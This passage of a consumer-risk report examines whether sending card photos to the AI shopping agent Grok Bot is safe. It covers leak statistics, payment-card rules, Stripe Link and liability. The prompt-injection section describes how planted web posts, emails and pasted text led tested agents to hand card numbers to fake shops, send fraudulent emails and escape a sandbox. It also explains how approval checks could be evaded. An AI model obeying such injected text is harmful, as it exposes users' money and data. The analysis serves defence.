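Musk's "never happened yet" could refer to both wrong purchases and leaked cards, or only to leaked cards. In RedUSERS' Spanish version, the remark comes directly after the mention of a leaked card. The narrower reading is easier to believe, because an agent with so many users has very probably bought somebody the wrong thing.

Musk's reply, read as a statement about leaked cards, is consistent with both October cases, since neither exposed a full card number. The large leak in November came later and from a different product. A smaller leak from Grok Bot could have gone unreported or attracted little attention, before or after his reply, so the public record is not enough to confirm that he was right.

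Even if he was right, a clean record means little unless we know how many purchases it covers. Suppose each purchase independently has the same probability *p* of leaking the card. The probability of no leaks in *n* purchases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Unless *n* is small, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

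| Purchases with no leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks per million purchases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 |

The bound is the highest leak rate that the clean record can't rule out at this level of confidence. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. The traveller's single booking rules out almost nothing. A thousand clean purchases would reassure someone who plans to use the bot once, but if a company had hundreds of thousands of users and a leak rate of 0.3%, cards would be stolen regularly.

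Musk did not say how many purchases he was counting. If 1% of the 800,000 paid weekly users reported in early November had each made one purchase by sending a card photo, that would be 8,000 purchases, and the bound would be about 1 in 2,700. This would be fairly good evidence of safety if SpaceX could be sure of hearing about every leak.

SpaceX almost certainly could not have learned of every leak by the time Musk wrote, because card fraud can come late and be hard to trace. If it would have learned of only a fraction *d* of leaks by then, the bound rises to about 3/(*nd*). With 1,000 purchases and one leak in a hundred detected, the bound is 30%, which is not reassuring. The value of *d* is unknown, but it was probably low in mid-October, because Musk had recommended card photos less than five days earlier and few thieves would have had time to use a card that leaked as a result.

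The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent. That fits mistakes like the one in Mac's Slack better than it fits a break-in, where someone could take thousands of card photos from the stored chats at once. For break-ins, a thousand purchases on the same servers are closer to one trial than to a thousand, so it makes more sense to count the time without a break-in. By the same method, the nine clean weeks between Grok Bot's launch and Musk's reply would rule out only break-ins more frequent than about one every three weeks. Nobody would expect them that often, so the clean record adds almost nothing to what one would already have guessed about this risk.

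A researcher could run a better test by sending Grok Bot photos of a thousand new virtual cards, each with its own number, without using the cards anywhere else or letting the bot buy anything. Any later attempt to charge one would be strong evidence of a leak at Grok Bot or one of its suppliers. If a year passed with no such attempt, the researcher could put the rate of leaks leading to attempted fraud within a year below about 0.3%, but the overall leak rate would still be uncertain.

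## What experiments show about prompt injection against agents that pay

Shane Mac's bank balances reached Slack without anyone attacking Grok Bot, but a thief could deliberately try to make an agent leak a card number by planting text for it to read and obey. In an early test of this technique, called prompt injection, an agent that started from a planted forum post gave card details to a fake shop every time. Some newer models resist nearly all of researchers' attacks, but a security company that tested Grok Bot in 2026 found a serious flaw.

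### Why an agent that pays is exposed

Prompt injection can lead to theft when an agent has something worth stealing, reads text written by strangers and can send data out. Removing any one of these would prevent most thefts. An agent that only summarises web pages may read a lot of hostile text, but it has no card details to steal. A booking agent needs all three, because it has to pay, read airline booking pages and submit forms.

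A thief would also get the card number through a form that the agent submits. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, point out that giving a card number to a trusted shop is acceptable, but giving the same number to a scammer is harmful. A filter that checks only what the agent types cannot tell these cases apart. It would also have to check who runs the page and whether the user wanted to buy anything there.

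Prompt injection exploits a weakness in how language models take in text. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the software around a model usually marks a web page as the result of a tool, which gives the model a clue that the text did not come from the user. Developers train their models to treat such text as material to work on and not as orders, but a model can fail to do what it was trained to do. In conventional software, a careful programmer can keep commands apart from data, so that a surname typed into a form never runs as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate the two inside a language model, so researchers report a model's resistance as a percentage.

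### Where hostile text could enter a flight booking

Suppose a user sends Grok Bot a card photo and asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon next Friday. The bot first searches the web and reads titles, advertisements and perhaps forum posts about cheap fares, most of them written by strangers. An attacker who plants text at this stage would mainly be trying to draw the bot to a site the attacker controls.

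The bot might then open a page that imitates an airline's site. The page can steal a card without prompt injection, because a bot that misidentifies it as the real site will fill in the payment form. If the bot might otherwise stop, prompt injection could still get it to enter the card details. It could also get the bot to enter information that no ticket requires.

A real airline's site is much safer, though it may still carry advertisements or other outside content. On such a site, the more likely harm is an unwanted purchase, such as a more expensive fare or an insurance policy. The money would go to a real business, and the user would probably see the charge. Travel agencies and comparison sites carry more text from sellers who want the bot to choose their offers.

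Attackers can also reach the bot through email. The bot may open the user's inbox to find a booking confirmation or a code, and anyone who knows the address can send a message there. A fake airline notice could cause the bot to make a second payment or send the card details to a stranger. One early user told Business Insider that he still used Grok Bot but had not connected it to his email, according to Constantin. Leaving email unconnected keeps most hostile email away from the bot.

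Li and colleagues warn that card details may stay in an agent's long-term memory well after a purchase, without the user knowing. If Grok Bot can still find the card in an old chat or a saved file, a hostile page it reads a month later, during a task unrelated to the booking, could expose it.

### An early experiment with card details

Li and colleagues, at Columbia University and the University of Maryland, tested this kind of theft on Computer Use, an agent Anthropic launched in October 2024. They put card numbers and addresses in the agent's standing instructions, where the model could read them much as a model can read a card photo in a chat. They invented a refrigerator, built a website for it with a card form, and wrote Reddit posts that led to the site. They chose an obscure product to avoid disrupting real shoppers, and they saved nothing the agent submitted.

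The agent gave the fake site private data, such as the card number and address, in all 10 trials that started from one of the Reddit posts. It did so in none of the 10 trials in which the researchers gave it the link to the fake site directly.

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on agents' trust in well-known platforms. That is plausible, but the two conditions also differed in that only the Reddit post contained instructions to the agent. Putting the same post on an unknown website would have separated the effect of the instructions from that of Reddit's reputation.

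Ten trials are few, but the difference is too large to be luck. At 95% confidence, the true success rate was above about 74% from the Reddit post and below about 26% from the direct link. However, every trial used the same post, so the result shows that one attack worked reliably on one agent but is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general.

The researchers also didn't measure how often a shopper's agent would come across such a post. That would have required flooding popular pages with hostile text, which they declined to do to protect the people using those pages. Their 100% is therefore the success rate once an agent has reached the post.

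The same agent failed in other ways that matter to cardholders. It downloaded and ran an untrustworthy file in 10 out of 10 trials. It also sent fraudulent emails in its user's name in 10 out of 10 trials. Half of those emails asked the user's parent for credit card information, so an attack on one person's agent can also put a relative's card at risk.

In another of their experiments, an agent called PaperQA searched a collection of more than 10,000 documents for the best way to make a chemical. In all 100 trials, it picked a document that the researchers had planted, although the collection also held legitimate alternatives. Musk advised letting Grok Bot search the internet for the best deal. A shopping agent with the same weakness could make unwanted purchases from whichever seller had tailored a page to attract it, even if no card details leaked.

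The agents tested are about two years old, and one of them, MultiOn, went offline before the researchers could measure its success rate. The experiment is still the closest match to the card photo method among the tests described here, because the agent had a full card number and a form to enter it in.

### How newer models perform

Anthropic has published detailed figures on prompt injection, which matter for Grok Bot because Musk said the bot would use Claude Opus 5.5. Other developers have published fewer comparable figures. The technology news site VentureBeat compared what four companies had published by about mid-2026. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connected apps. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta reported on a benchmark of 97 tasks. A model without a published failure rate may be no safer than a model with a high one.

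In an undated article about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three ways it addresses prompt injection. It trains the model on simulated web pages that contain injected instructions and rewards it for refusing them. It runs separate models, called classifiers, that scan incoming content for attacks. It also pays people to look for new attacks, because they still find more inventive ones than automated systems do.

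Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known prompt injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the newest safeguards. Each rate is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so roughly 30 to 45 attacks succeeded despite those safeguards. Anthropic called a rate of around 1% a meaningful risk and wrote that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

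Most of that improvement came from the safeguards around the model. This matters for Grok Bot because a company that pays to use a Claude model does not necessarily get all the safeguards Anthropic builds into its browser extension.

Few attacks succeeded against two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, even without safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, compares several models on browser use with the safeguards switched off. The rates below are for models with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts.

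| Model | Successful attacks in browser use, no safeguards |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% |

Opus 4.8 did far worse here than Opus 4.5 had done in the earlier test, most likely because Anthropic had made the attacks harder in the meantime. Reading the two sets of results as one trend would therefore be a mistake.

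In the table, attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, although both come from the same company and Mythos is the more capable model. Musk promised that Grok Bot would use whichever model was "most likely to give you the best outcome", but the model that is best at finding a cheap fare may be worse than others at ignoring malicious instructions on a web page.

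The AI news site The Decoder reports in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that, with Anthropic's safeguards on, the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 fell to zero across 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, though it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

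Claude Opus 5.5, the model that Musk named, came out in September 2026. It did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (2026), and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant. Digital Matters reports that it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested on Gray Swan's benchmark. If Grok Bot uses Opus 5.5 to read web pages, the Opus 5 rate of about 4% without safeguards is a reasonable estimate of how often attacks in this kind of test would succeed, though it may be too high.

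Anthropic found one exception, which is that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters could not establish the size of this regression. It may occur because pasted text lacks the marking that a web page gets, so the model has to identify the user's request from the words alone. Someone who pastes a "special fare" email into the chat and asks the bot to book it would be exposed to this kind of attack.

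### Tests of Grok and Grok Bot

Profero, an Israeli security company, tested Grok Bot and found that a single malicious command injected into the agent was enough to break out of its isolated workspace and gain full control of the server. *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reported the finding. An attacker with that control could take over connected services such as email. Profero says it reported the flaw on 24 August and that it was still open more than 75 days and 240 software updates later. If so, the flaw was open when the traveller sent the card photo in October.

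The ynet account gives no success rate and does not mention payment cards. It also does not make clear whether "the server" is only the victim's own cloud computer or a machine shared with other customers. Even if it is only the victim's, an attacker who controls it can search it directly for saved card details, without having to get them through the model.

A researcher at the security company Adversa found a related weakness in the Grok assistant, a different product from Grok Bot. A web page could cause the assistant to send a user's personal data to an attacker, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). The finding does not show how often such a page would work against Grok Bot. SpaceXSI had known of the problem since June, but the attack still worked in August. This delay and Profero's timeline suggest that users should not count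 on SpaceXSI to fix injection flaws quickly.

Neither piece of research shows how often Grok Bot gives card details to a hostile page. Anthropic's rates cannot be used to estimate this, because they describe Claude models in Anthropic's test set-up, while Grok Bot also uses SpaceXSI's own models, runs its models with different software and has its own defence.

### Auto Review and approval cards

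That defence is Auto Review, which checks each action before the Bot carries it out, whether it is running a command, using a connected app or operating the computer. Most actions go ahead without the user noticing. If Auto Review flags an action for the user to decide on, the Bot posts an approval card in the chat with the proposed action and its details, and waits for an answer.

When Auto Review checks an action, it takes into account what the user asked for in their own messages. Text from an email or a web page does not count as the user's request, according to the guide that SpaceXSI updated on 23 November. This rule is meant to counter prompt injection. If an email causes the Bot's main model to try to send the credit card number to a stranger, Auto Review should detect that the user never asked for this and either stop the action or show the user a card. Some of these cards warn that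 the action shares data outside the chat, which would be a strong sign that something had gone wrong.

The rule gives less protection when the harmful action looks like the task. A user who follows Musk's advice asks for the best deal anywhere on the internet, so paying an unfamiliar shop fits the request. To prevent the theft, Auto Review would have to recognise that the shop is fake, which the Bot's main model has already failed to do. A request that names the airline is easier to protect, because a payment page at any address other than the airline's would not match.

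Pasted text could also be a weak point, because it sits inside the user's own message, where Auto Review looks for what the user wants. SpaceXSI's guide does not explain how Auto Review handles an email that the user has copied into the chat. If it treats the whole message as the user's request, it could mistake hostile instructions in the email for the user's own.

An approval card only helps if the user reads it. SpaceXSI tells users not to approve an action when they cannot identify its target or effect. If an airline is fake, the name on the card may look right but the web address may be slightly wrong, which someone approving on a phone between meetings could easily miss. The "Always allow" button is particularly risky because it saves a rule that lets similar actions run without asking, although Auto Review can still stop them for another reason.

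The Bot may also show no approval card. A payment card saved in Vault fills in at checkout without a separate approval, and the guide does not cover what happens when the Bot reads the number from a photo. The traveller did not mention an approval step.

An "Ask first" rule that covers only purchases might stop the Bot only after a fake site has the card details, because a web page can read what a visitor types before the visitor presses any button. A rule that makes the Bot ask before it enters card details on any site would be safer. These rules work only when Auto Review is on. It is on by default, but most users can switch it off, and the Bot then acts without checking.

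In its guide, SpaceXSI describes Auto Review as "model-based" and advises users to combine it with explicit approval limits and "least privilege", which means giving the Bot only the access a job requires. A language model that checks another language model can make the same kinds of mistakes, and the guide includes no figure for how many attacks Auto Review catches. Sending a card photo is close to the opposite of least privilege, because it gives the Bot a reusable card number for a single purchase. A single-use card would at least limit what a thief could do with the number.

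### An illustration: fifty hostile pages

Even if each attack rarely succeeds, the overall risk grows with the number of attacks an agent meets. If each hostile page has a probability *p* of making the agent give up the card, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* pages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 50, this is about 39%.

These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for Grok Bot. The calculation assumes that all 50 pages are hostile, but most web pages are not. If one page in a thousand were hostile, a figure that is also invented, an agent that read 50 pages per booking would lose the card in about one of every 2,000 bookings (0.05%). A single user might accept that risk, but it would mean about 500 stolen cards across a million bookings.

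Independence means that the outcome on one page does not affect the outcome on the next. Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 can be used to test that assumption because they give the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The measured rates come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

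| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula does fairly well for ten attempts but badly for a hundred, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If the model reliably resists a certain kind of trick, the hundredth attempt at it is no more likely to work than the first. A test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, the rate by the 200th would be almost exactly 100%.

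The 39% is therefore probably somewhat too high, even for a user whose agent did meet 50 hostile pages. But the same dependence is a problem for SpaceX, which promised to compensate users for leaked cards, because a trick that works on one user's Bot will probably work on many others. Thefts could come in large batches after a long quiet period.

### From laboratory rates to the risk of one booking

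A thief can profit from a hostile page only if the agent comes across the page, obeys it and gets past any further checks, and the thief then finds a way to use the card. The laboratory rates cover only the middle steps, because the researchers supplied the hostile page themselves and no real bank had to decide whether to approve a fraudulent charge.

The first step depends heavily on the errand. The traveller seems to have already chosen an airline, and a bot that goes straight to a well-known airline's site may encounter no hostile text. Its risk could then be far below any rate in these experiments. Searching the web for the cheapest fare is more dangerous, because criminals have good reason to put fake offers where bargain hunters look.

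The kind of task matters almost as much. When Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment without safeguards, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, but it often succeeded when the same model operated a computer through the screen. Booking a flight is much more like the second case. The headline rates cover attacks on browser agents in general, and a model might protect a card number more or less carefully than what was at stake in the average test.

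It is hard to tell whether real attackers would do better or worse than those in the laboratory. Anthropic's automated attacker could try a hundred times in each environment, which is more effort than most criminals will put into one victim. But criminals can reuse whatever works, and they can keep looking for months after a company has published its results. They will also have more reason to look as more people give agents their cards, so an attack success rate measured in September may be out of date by December.

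A fair comparison would also count people's mistakes. Shoppers type their card numbers into fake sites too, and an agent that checks web addresses carefully might protect some of them. Li and colleagues answered this objection in 2025 by saying that their agents fell for simple scams that most humans would easily recognise. But they did not test any humans, and their answer is less convincing for a model that resists 96% of attacks without safeguards than for one that gave up the card every time. Even with better training, an agent that keeps the card in its chat history can lose it on any page it reads afterwards, whereas a person who falls for a fake airline page loses the card only on that page.

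## How card rules and agent payment systems limit exposure

A thief who got into a user's chat history would gain much less if it contained no working card details. Card industry rules limit what companies may keep after a purchase, and newer payment systems let an agent buy a ticket without the real card number. Grok Bot gained one such system, Stripe Link, in late August 2026, about six weeks before Musk recommended sending card photos.

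### What PCI DSS requires

PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard for organisations that store, process or transmit card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, set up by the major card brands, maintains it. Version 4.0.1 came out in June 2024, according to the payments developer Alejandro Revilla. The Council was still publishing guidance for that version in July 2026 (Malone, 2026, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*).

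The strictest rule for a card photo concerns the security code. A shop may ask for the code but may not keep it, even encrypted, after authorisation, when the bank answers the payment request, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are merchants allowed to request card-verification codes/values from cardholders?* Organisations can meet some parts of the standard with their own method if it achieves the same aim, but not this one, according to WithPCI's *3.3.1.2 The card verification code is not stored upon completion*, a copy of the rule on an unofficial site. The main exception to the storage ban is for banks that issue cards and companies that support them.

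An airline that follows this rule deletes the security code once the bank approves or declines the payment. A thief who later steals its database may get card numbers, but not the codes that many shops ask for. If the traveller's photo showed the code and is still in the chat history, anyone who gets into the chat can get both the number and the code, so the chat could be a better target than the airline.

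According to the security firm Encryption Consulting, organisations may store the card number but must protect it, for example by encrypting it or replacing it with a substitute. Encrypted storage could therefore be enough for a photo of the front of a card whose security code is on the back. If the photo also shows the code, the company would have to delete the photo or blank out the code after the purchase.

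The standard also bans sending unprotected card numbers by email, text message or chat, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can unencrypted PANs be sent over e-mail, instant messaging, SMS, or chat?* (2025). A company may still ask customers for card details in a chat, but it must then protect the channel, and the systems behind it come under the standard, as the Council's *Are entities allowed to request that cardholder data be provided* (2025) explains. Apps like Grok Bot's normally encrypt their connection to the server, so this is probably the easiest of the three rules to meet. Encrypting the connection does not protect a picture that stays in the chat afterwards.

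None of these rules binds the traveller. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Is the cardholder in scope for PCI DSS?* (2025) answers its title question with only the word "No," so cardholders do not breach the standard by photographing their own cards and sending the picture to an AI agent, even if doing so is unwise.

### Does the standard reach a company that receives a card photo?

It is less clear whether the rules bind SpaceXSI and Cursor, because neither company sells the flight and the user, not the airline, chose to give them the card.

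The PCI Security Standards Council intends PCI DSS for all entities that store, process or transmit card data. A company that receives a card photo, keeps it in a chat and enters the digits on an airline's website arguably does all three. The Council has also discussed agents that pay on behalf of cardholders. Its *AI Principles* states that the requirements on stored and transmitted card data "apply equally to AI-based systems".

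The closest official guidance covers companies whose software runs on a consumer's phone or computer. They may not store card security codes for consumers, even to make future purchases easier, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *If an organization provides software or functionality that runs on a consumer's*. The ban includes password vaults in which a service provider keeps the codes. The customer's permission "has no validity for PCI DSS", so a company could not justify keeping the code because the user sent the photo voluntarily.

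The same answer does not apply to card details that consumers enter into their own devices, because the Council treats such a device much like the card itself. SpaceXSI's best argument would be that a cloud computer assigned to one user is that user's device. But SpaceXSI runs the computer and keeps a copy of its data, which makes the computer rather unlike a user's own phone. The argument is even weaker for the chat history, which is stored outside the cloud computer.

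SpaceXSI could also point out that email providers and photo backup services must hold many card photos, and few people would call them payment businesses. But an email provider does not read the card and pay with it, as Grok Bot does.

SpaceX also could not easily describe the photos as unexpected, because after Musk told the public to put a photo in the chat, it could expect some people to do it. The Council has separate advice for merchants that receive card details through a channel not meant for them. They should either secure the channel or stop customers from using it for card data, and PCI Security Standards Council (2012) guidance adds that staff should remove card details from an email before replying to it.

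If the standard does cover Grok Bot, the Council leaves enforcement to the card brands and to acquirers, the banks that handle card payments for merchants, according to WithPCI's *2 PCI DSS Applicability Information*. This works well for an airline, which cannot take cards without an acquirer. But when Grok Bot fills in the airline's payment form, the acquirer sees what looks like an ordinary customer and may not know that another company is holding the card details. SpaceX presumably has an acquirer for its own subscriptions, which could ask how it handles card photos, but it is unknown whether any has done so.

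Revilla argues that version 4.0.1 does not address AI agents, and that the Council's first AI guidance, from March 2025, covered only how assessors may use AI. The *AI Principles* go further, but they are only guidance, apart from the duty to follow the existing standards.

The PCI Data Security Standard seems to cover a company that keeps card photos and pays with them, and its rule on security codes would be the hardest for such a company to meet. The PCI Security Standards Council does not appear to have published an answer that settles whether the standard applies to an agent working for the cardholder. Users should not assume that anyone in the card industry has checked how Grok Bot stores their photos.

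Vault may fit the rules even less well than a photo does. According to SpaceXSI, a Bot can see the security code of a card saved there, so the code must be kept between purchases, much like in the password vault in the Council's answer. Unless SpaceXSI has an arrangement with a card issuer or payment company that its guide does not describe, Vault would be keeping the code by design, whereas a photo stays in the chat only incidentally.

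### How Stripe Link pays for a purchase

The PCI Security Standards Council suggests that AI systems make payments with single-use card numbers or payment tokens, preferably with limits on the amount, the merchant and how long they work. Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, can provide single-use cards to AI agents. Stripe confirms that it helps power payments for Grok Bot, where it was at first available only to US users.

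Link describes the process for users, and Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes it for developers. A flight booking would go roughly like this:

1. The user connects Grok Bot to a Link account. This involves giving Link identity and payment details, setting up a passkey and authorising the connection.
2. The Bot finds a flight, goes to the checkout and sends Link a "spend request". The request gives the amount, the seller's name and web address, and a description of at least 100 characters.
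3. The user reads the request in Link's app or on its website and approves it with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. Link does not accept a password.
4. Link places a hold for that amount on the user's real card and gives the Bot a temporary card, with its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. The Bot enters the temporary card on the airline's payment page, and the final price is charged to the user's real card through Link.

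The temporary card can be used only once and expires after a set time. In the example in Stripe's developer guide, it expires 12 hours after the request.

The Bot never receives the real card number, but it may well receive the temporary one. Stripe warns developers that a careless set-up can write the temporary number and security code into the model's context, chat transcripts and logs, and recommends saving them to a protected file instead. Grok Bot's method is unknown. Any copies hardly matter after the purchase, because the temporary number no longer works.

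The Bot also cannot spend more than the approved amount. If a $600 fare rises to $680 during checkout, the Bot has to ask the user to approve the higher amount. If the Bot were using a card photo, nothing in the payment itself would stop it from paying the extra $80.

The approval step can go wrong if the user is slow to respond. Link's user guide gives 30 minutes to answer a request in one place and 10 minutes in another. According to the developer guide, users have 30 minutes but Stripe's software stops waiting after 10 by default, which may explain the difference. A user who approves after 15 minutes might find that the Bot has already stopped waiting, and should check for an existing order before asking it to try again.

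The protection from the approval step also depends on the user's settings. When Stripe launched the wallet, users had to review every request, though the company planned to let agents make some purchases without asking, according to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Link now advertises that users can approve either each purchase or a budget for the agent to spend. Its user guide still describes an approval for every purchase, so it is unclear whether Grok Bot users can choose a budget. A budget would save time on a weekly grocery order, but the user would lose the chance to notice a strange seller before the agent pays.

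It is hard to tell how many people use this method. Stripe reported 38-fold monthly growth in purchases by agents but gave no absolute count. The figure also doesn't show how many of the purchases went through Grok Bot.

### Payment tokens from Visa and Mastercard

A payment token also replaces the card number, but it can work for more than one purchase. The card network records which card the token stands for and the limits on its use, such as to one agent or one merchant. The network checks each payment request against those limits before passing it to the bank that issued the card. Phone wallets already work in much the same way, so a shop that accepts a phone payment does not receive the number printed on the card.

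Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes for AI agents in April 2025. Visa Intelligent Commerce lets agents pay with tokens instead of card numbers, and Mastercard Agent Pay lets verified agents buy things within rules that the customer sets, according to Grigera Naón's *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (2026). Verification lets the seller and the bank see that an agent is paying and identify which one, which they can't do with a card photo or an ordinary single-use card.

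By the end of August 2026, Visa's programme was in use inside Grok, the chatbot on X, through PayBox, a payment tool from the crypto payments company MoonPay. Grigera Naón reports that users could ask the chatbot to book flights. PayBox sends card payments through Visa's system for agents without storing or accessing the real card number, according to The Paypers' *MoonPay expands PayBox payment tool to Grok*. Users can approve every payment with a passkey or let the AI spend within limits they set. So when Musk gave his advice in October, SpaceX's other Grok product could already pay for a flight without the card number.

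It is less clear whether Grok Bot can use these tokens. SpaceXSI's guide to approvals and payments does not mention the Visa or Mastercard programmes. Stripe described support for agent tokens in Link as "coming soon" when it launched the wallet, and may have added that support since. In late 2026, some AI agents could use tokens, but Grok Bot users could not count on having them.

The main practical difficulty is that some tokens work only at checkouts built to accept them. A single-use card has an ordinary card number, so it works in an ordinary payment form, and the seller need not know that an agent is involved. With Link, the Bot can complete the payment step on a supported Stripe checkout by putting a single token into a hidden field. On a regular card form, it has to use a single-use card instead.

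### Five ways to give Grok Bot a card

The table compares the card photo with four alternatives. The last entry describes the card networks' programmes in general, because Grok Bot may not support them.

| Method | What the model sees | What a thief could reuse | Does each purchase need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo in the chat | Almost certainly everything in the picture | The real card details, at many shops, until the bank replaces the card | Not necessarily; Auto Review, a user's rule or the bank may ask |
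| Card saved in Vault | The real number and security code, in chats in the Grok Bot app | The real card details, as with a photo | No, unless the user writes an "Ask first" rule |
| Secure Form, without saving the card | None of the values typed in, according to SpaceXSI | The real card details, if a thief gets them from the seller or the form leads to a fake site | In effect yes, because the user enters the card each time |
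| Single-use card from Link | Possibly the temporary number and code, never the real ones | Before the purchase, up to the approved amount; afterwards, nothing | Yes, unless the user has approved a budget |
| Payment token | The token at most, not the real number | A token that should fail outside its set conditions | Depends on the service; PayBox lets the user choose |

A Secure Form hides the card from the model, but the seller still receives the real number. The form therefore protects against a leak from the chat but not a data breach at the seller. A single-use card protects against both, so it is the better choice for a user who lets the bot search the web and pick the shop. Its advantage is smaller if the user has already chosen a well-known airline.

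### The same $600 flight, with the details stolen afterwards

Suppose a user whose credit card has a $5,000 limit and no balance asks Grok Bot to book a $600 flight, and the booking goes well. A month later, before the user has paid the card bill, a thief breaks into the stored chats and copies every card detail in them.

If the user sent a photo, the thief has the number and expiry date, and perhaps the security code. The user has $4,400 of credit left, so the thief could spend roughly that much at most. The bank may well block the thief much sooner, because a run of expensive purchases at unfamiliar shops looks suspicious. Even if the bank stops the first attempt, the user has to replace the card and update every subscription that used it.

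If the user paid through Link, the thief can find only the temporary card. The airline has already charged it and it expired weeks ago, so the thief cannot use it. The real card number was never in the chat, so the user does not need a new card.

A theft before the booking is complete would be more serious. If a prompt injection makes the Bot send the temporary card to a criminal just after the user has approved the payment, the criminal could try to charge up to $600. Stolen card details from a photo would put the whole $5,000 at risk. The temporary card would be less useful to the criminal if it worked only at the approved seller. Hill says Stripe can limit its cards by merchant, but Stripe has not made clear how strictly it does so for Grok Bot.

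A leaked single-use card number would also be easier to trace than a regular card number stolen from a photo, because it is used for only one purchase. If a criminal tries to use an old temporary number, Stripe can see which purchase it was for, so the leak must have come from one of the few companies involved in that booking.

### What a single-use card does not prevent

A single-use card does little to stop the Bot from buying the wrong ticket. A flight on the wrong Friday may cost the same $600, and Link warns that the user is giving "only an approval of the proposed spend amount". The request's description may help if it names the date and the user reads it. But the Bot writes that description, so if it has misread the airline's calendar, it could state the date the user wanted while the basket contains a ticket for another day.

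Approval is also weak protection against a fraudulent seller. If the Bot tries to buy from a fake travel agency, the approval request will show the agency's name, its web address and a plausible reason for the purchase. The user may then approve it with a fingerprint, and the criminals will get the $600. The single-use card limits the loss to that amount and hides the real card number from them.

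An attacker who takes over the Bot could use it to send new spend requests without stealing a card number. The user's approval would be the main obstacle. The attacker might time a request to arrive just after the user has asked for something similar, or keep sending requests until the user approves one out of habit. If the user has already approved a budget, the attacker could spend it without further approval. Link lets users disconnect an agent, which also cancels its open requests and temporary cards, but users would first have to notice the takeover.

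Passengers often cancel or change flights, and a refund to a temporary card involves more steps than a refund to the user's real one. The airline may send the money to the temporary card, and Link then has to return it to the real card. Link advises customers to keep the airline's confirmation in case the money does not arrive.

### Why someone might still send a photo

In November, Link's guide listed its wallet for agents as available only to people who had created their accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore. Stripe's developer guide listed only the United States and Canada in October, so either the service had expanded or one of the guides was out of date. Eligibility depends on the country where the user first opened the account, so changing the address later does not help. A traveller in Brazil or Britain would need another method. The airline can be in a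 different country from the user.

Link does not suit every purchase. It may reject a payment card because of its brand, currency or country of issue, even if the same card works in Link's ordinary checkout, and it restricts some kinds of goods and services. Users also have a spending limit that they cannot raise, and Link does not publish a single figure for it. Some websites block all automated purchases, and a card photo would not get the Bot past those blocks.

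Many people will send a photo because it takes seconds, while Link requires an account, identity details, a passkey and an approval for each purchase. Some users may also be reluctant to give another company a record of what they buy. That concern is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to send a photo, which gives the real card details to Cursor and at least one AI company.

Users who don't use Link still have better options than photographing their main card. Some banks offer virtual card numbers that the customer can cap or cancel, and a prepaid card with a small balance also limits the loss. The user could enter either one through a Secure Form without saving it. If a user loaded $620 onto a prepaid card and spent $600 on a booking, a thief who then got hold of the card could spend at most $20.

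## Who pays if something goes wrong

If a stranger spends money with card details leaked through Grok Bot, the bank will usually refund the user. It will usually refuse if the user's own bot bought the wrong ticket, and under the Grok Bot contract, the user bears that loss too. Musk promised that SpaceX would cover it, but it is doubtful that a user could force the company to pay.

### What the Grok Bot contract leaves to the user

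Cursor's Grok Bot Terms make customers solely responsible for anything the bot does on their behalf ("Agentic Actions"), "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized" by the customer. If a customer asks for a Friday flight and the bot books one for Saturday, the customer pays for it.

The main exception is for losses that the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused. In mid-August, Cursor moved its disputes from arbitration to Texas courts, under Texas law, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms. Texas's rules on punitive damages define gross negligence as knowingly going ahead with conduct that carries an extreme risk. An ordinary software bug would not meet that definition.

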